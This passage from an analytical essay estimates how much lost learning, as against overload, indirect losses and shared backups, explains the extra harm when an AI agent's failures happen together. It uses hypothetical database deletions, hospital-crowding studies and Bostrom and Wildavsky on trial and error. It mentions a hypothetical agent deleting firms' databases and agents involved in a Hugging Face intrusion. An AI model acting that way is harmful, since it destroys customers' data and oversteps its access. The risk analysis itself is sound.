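If learning would have prevented *L* units of harm and all the other causes together add *E*, lost learning explains *L*/(*L* + *E*) of the extra badness. With a quick and complete fix, *L* is 95, so the other causes would have to nearly double the harm from the hundred deletions to matter as much as lost learning. With a fix that prevents only a fifth of later harms, they would have to add 19% to that harm.

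These shares depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the developer could somehow prevent ninety-five of the deletions while the other five still came in one afternoon. Five deletions would overload nobody, so the badness would fall from 130 to 5, and lost learning would explain the whole difference. Both answers are defensible, because preventing most of the harms also prevents the overload they would have caused. The *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result, averages over the possible orders and assigns 110 of the 125 units, or 88%, to lost learning. The 76% in the table is therefore the lowest of the three answers. The order makes no difference when the total is fixed, because learning then prevents none of the harms.

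### How much can the other causes add?

Overload can grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose only the developer's specialists can restore a deleted database, and they can restore five a day. If the deletions come three or four days apart, each of the hundred firms waits at most a day, for a total of at most 100 days. If all hundred come together, the last five firms wait twenty days, and the total is 1,050 days. With fifty at once, the total would be 275 days, so doubling the number of failures makes the total wait almost four times as long.

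Hospital data are better evidence than invented queues. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave ...* (2024) describes a study of 223,380 COVID-19 patients at 620 American hospitals in the second half of 2021. About 15% of the patients died. The researchers attributed 7,375 of those deaths to crowding, an increase of about 28% over the deaths that would have happened without it. This is close to the 30% in the database example, although the uncertainty range is about 21% to 35%. The study is observational, so patients who arrived during surges may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

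The study also supports treating overload and lost learning as separate causes. Crowding harmed patients early in the pandemic, when doctors were still learning to treat the disease, and continued to harm them well after that. It affected hospitals with the most advanced equipment as much as small ones.

*Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) estimated how excess deaths rise as intensive care units fill. Its model predicted 12,000 excess deaths two weeks after units across the United States were 75% full, and 80,000 if they were more than 100% full. But excess deaths include deaths from COVID-19 itself, which also rise when more people are ill, so overload cannot explain the whole increase.

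Indirect losses can be larger than this. According to *Quantifying Global Cyclone Losses* (2026), a storm's supply-chain effects can cost more than the initial destruction, and storms with similar direct damage can cause very different total losses, depending on which industries they hit. If indirect losses only equalled the direct damage, the hundred deletions would cause 230 units of loss, and lost learning would explain 95 of 225, or 42%, even with a prompt and complete fix.

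Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a much worse scenario from AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, in which a severe AI failure causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The wider cost could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew their cover and businesses used less AI. AIUC does not present this as a forecast. If wider costs were ten times the direct damage, lost learning would explain only about 8% of the difference in the database example. The order of the steps can also matter a great deal here, because a fix after the first few losses would presumably have kept insurers from withdrawing.

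### When one large failure is cheaper

When the total harm is fixed, simultaneous harms are not always worse. Cidon, Rumble and colleagues asked engineers who run large data centres whether they would rather lose a little data often or a lot rarely (*Copysets*, 2013). An engineering lead at Facebook strongly preferred fewer, larger losses. After each loss, staff have to find the missing data in backups or recompute it, which takes about as long for a small loss as for a large one. An engineer at Google pointed out that other operators might prefer frequent small losses, because restoring a lot of data at once strains the system.

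The two engineers were describing different costs, one that makes scattered failures worse and one that makes simultaneous failures worse. Suppose that each incident in the database example costs an extra 0.5 units to investigate, whatever its size. A hundred scattered deletions then cost 150 units, while a hundred in one afternoon cost 130.5, even with the overload. The afternoon is worse only if the fixed cost per incident is below about 0.3 units. Lost learning doesn't affect this comparison, because the number of deletions is the same either way.

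### Counting the same loss twice

A forecast may already include the cost of lost learning. Suppose an analyst believes that the triggers have a 10% chance of coming together, which would cause 100 deletions, and a 90% chance of coming apart, which would cause 5. The expected number of deletions is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5.

If the triggers were certain to occur at different times, the expected total would be 5 deletions. The other 9.5 expected deletions come from losing the chance to learn. If the analyst also adds a penalty of 95 to the simultaneous case because it leaves no time to learn, the expected total rises to 24, about two-thirds too high.

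An analyst working from a list of reasons to worry about AI can easily make this mistake. The *AI Risk Manager Guide* from Chubb, a large insurer, lists separately that AI incidents unfold faster than people can respond and that errors repeat across transactions. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries at once. These are all good reasons to expect more harm from a single flaw. But an analyst who has already raised the expected number of harms because of them should not also count the missing time between failures as an additional harm.

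Some forecasts have the opposite problem and leave learning out. In Rheinberger and Treich's model, for example, each person's risk stays the same regardless of what has happened to others. An analyst who used such a model for the database agent would predict a hundred deletions whether or not the triggers coincided. The right correction is to lower the figure for scattered triggers to 5. Raising the figure for simultaneous triggers to 195 would also give the correct difference, but only a hundred firms use the agent.

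The formulas that Slovic and colleagues criticised, which raise the number of deaths to a power *α*, carry a similar risk. Overload or indirect losses may justify an *α* above 1. But a regulator who raises *α* because disasters leave no time to learn is counting the lost learning twice if the predicted number of deaths already includes its effect.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related complaint in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter about the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that any risk assessment already weighs outcomes by how awful they are, so an assessor who then decides to be conservative as well applies the same preference twice.

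An analyst can still add harms that the number of deletions leaves out, such as overload, indirect losses and the loss of any lessons about other flaws that people would have learned from scattered failures but not from a disaster.

### Survivable alone, unrecoverable together

Some harms do little damage one at a time but permanent damage when they happen together. The storage systems that Cidon and colleagues studied keep three copies of each piece of data on different machines. When one machine fails, the system restores its data from the remaining copies. This happens thousands of times a year in a large data centre, usually without any data being lost.

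After a power cut, however, 0.5% to 1% of the machines typically fail to restart. If 1% fail together, the chance that all three copies of a particular piece of data were on failed machines is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But such systems store millions of pieces. In one with 5,000 machines and randomly placed copies, the chance of losing at least one piece was 99.99%.

If the fifty machines in that example had failed one at a time, with enough time between failures to make new copies, the system would probably have lost nothing. The number of failures is the same in both cases, so lost learning cannot explain the difference. Time between failures helps because it allows the system to recover, even if nobody finds out why the machines failed.

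Losses that happen at once also do more harm in nature, where learning has no role. University of Helsinki's *New article out in Global Change Biology* describes a butterfly that lives in many separate patches of habitat. When the butterflies in one patch die out, butterflies from other patches can recolonise it. When the weather reduces numbers everywhere at once, fewer butterflies are left to recolonise empty patches, and the risk of extinction rises considerably.

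Insurers can run short of money when many claims arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, thinks the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI error. Insurers might be able to pay the same claims if they arrived over many years, because they would collect premiums in between.

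Suppose each of the hundred firms keeps its only backup on another firm's system, where the same agent manages it. A firm that loses its database on an ordinary day can restore it, so the loss does 1 unit of harm. If all the databases and backups disappear in one afternoon, nobody can restore anything, and each loss does 10 units of harm. Overload adds another 30, bringing the total to 1,030 units, compared with about 5 when the failures are spread over a year with a two-week response. Of the 1,025-unit difference, lost backups account for 900 (88%), lost learning for 95 (9%) and overload for 30 (3%).

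This division again gives lost learning the smallest possible share, since a fix that saved ninety-five firms would have saved their backups too. But it also shows that keeping backups out of the agent's reach is an easier way to limit the damage. Firms that did this would avoid the 900 units without any learning or time between deletions.

### Bostrom and Wildavsky on trial and error

Bostrom calls a harm *endurable* if its victims can recover from it and *terminal* if it kills or permanently cripples them. A terminal harm can be local. Losing its only database might be terminal for a firm but hardly affect the economy as a whole. An existential risk is one that would be terminal for humanity.

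People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes partly because these have happened many times and left survivors. Nobody can learn to manage extinction this way, so Bostrom argues for foresight and preventive action, even when it is expensive. Bostrom adds that people may not fear such disasters enough, because nobody has witnessed one.

This argument is about preventing extinction and does not imply that lost learning makes extinction worse. In the accounting used here, lost learning adds nothing to the loss, because after an extinction there are no later harms for a lesson to prevent. It matters beforehand, because people are less likely to prevent the first extinction when they have no earlier one to learn from.

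Wildavsky defended trial and error, arguing that new technologies become safe through use. Early models are unreliable, and people fix their faults as they gain experience. If a society forbids every trial that might go wrong, it has fewer mistakes to learn from, and more of the existing faults remain.

The defence holds only if the errors stay small. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety*, quotes the book's advice to sample the unknown "in small doses". The book also accepts that backups work only if they fail independently of what they back up. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that relying entirely on recovery after failures would overload people's ability to respond. Wildavsky therefore favoured a variety of energy sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the industry.

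An agent does not meet this condition if a flaw can affect all its copies in one afternoon. Each deletion may be small, but a hundred can happen together. A staged release reduces that number when the developer controls what triggers the failure. Using several different models might also help, although models from different companies share more errors than one would expect.

Bostrom and Wildavsky therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that where a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But they worried that, because the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, a society could exhaust its resources preparing for ones that never come. Bostrom is much more willing to spend those resources,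 because the loss he wants to prevent would be permanent and would include all future generations.

Short thought that Wildavsky relied too heavily on recovery. Damage to the environment, for example, might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Short also objected that the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who benefit from the trial. A bank's customers are in this position if the bank's new agent deletes their records.

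Morone and Woodhouse (1988) write in *Averting Catastrophe* that trial and error works badly when one error can affect huge numbers of people, when the damage is irreversible, when evidence of the error takes a long time to appear, or when there are too many possible errors to watch for. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Harms can therefore be spread over decades and still mostly occur before people have learned enough to prevent them.

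Morone and Woodhouse found that risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite many warnings. They considered luck and delayed effects as explanations, but also found that regulators often acted before harm occurred. Regulators limited the damage that a failure could do, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested for dangers in advance. Developers can still learn from tests like these even if the harms would later arrive all at once. A developer that can learn more before release therefore loses less when there is no time to learn afterwards.

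### The case for a large share and for a small one

Lost learning could explain a large share of the extra badness because software companies can act quickly. A developer that runs every copy of its agent can block a dangerous command within a day. If the deletions would otherwise have been spread over a year, this saves almost 99 of the hundred firms. Overload would have to double the harm to matter as much, and in the crowded hospitals it added about 28%. Firms with their own engineers and backups should need less outside help than patients in intensive care. Even when other losses are large, many of them result from harms that an early fix would have prevented.

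Someone arguing for a small share can reply that this assumes learning that developers might never have done. Operators often waste the time they have. If the developer takes 312 days to respond, as long as it took to trace the Therac-25 overdoses to software, spreading the deletions over a year saves only 14 firms. Lost learning then explains 14 of 44 units, or 32%. If indirect losses also equal the direct damage, the share falls to about 10%. Where victims need one another's help to recover, losing that help may cause most of the extra damage.

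The two sides disagree partly about how quickly the developer would have noticed the flaw, relative to the time between harms. OpenAI took 68 days from the first sign to recognise what its agents were doing before and during the Hugging Face intrusion. If the database agent's developer took that long to notice the first deletion, and then two weeks to fix the flaw, lost learning would still explain about 72% of the difference if the deletions would otherwise have been spread over a year, but only about 23% if they would have been spread over three months.

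They also disagree about how well the fix would have worked, and about what the victims share besides the flaw. A hundred firms that all need the same specialists, insurer or backup system can suffer much more from simultaneous failures than a hundred firms that can recover independently. Developers can estimate their response time from past incidents and test a fix by replaying failures. The harm from shared dependence is harder to estimate, because a developer may not know where its customers keep their backups. A drill in which many firms try to restore their data on the same day would provide some of the missing evidence.

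Lost learning seems more likely to explain the larger share of the extra badness when the developer hosts the agent, customers quickly notice its failures, and the triggers would otherwise have come months apart. This is much less plausible for downloaded copies that the developer cannot repair, or for agents that control something other systems need in order to recover.
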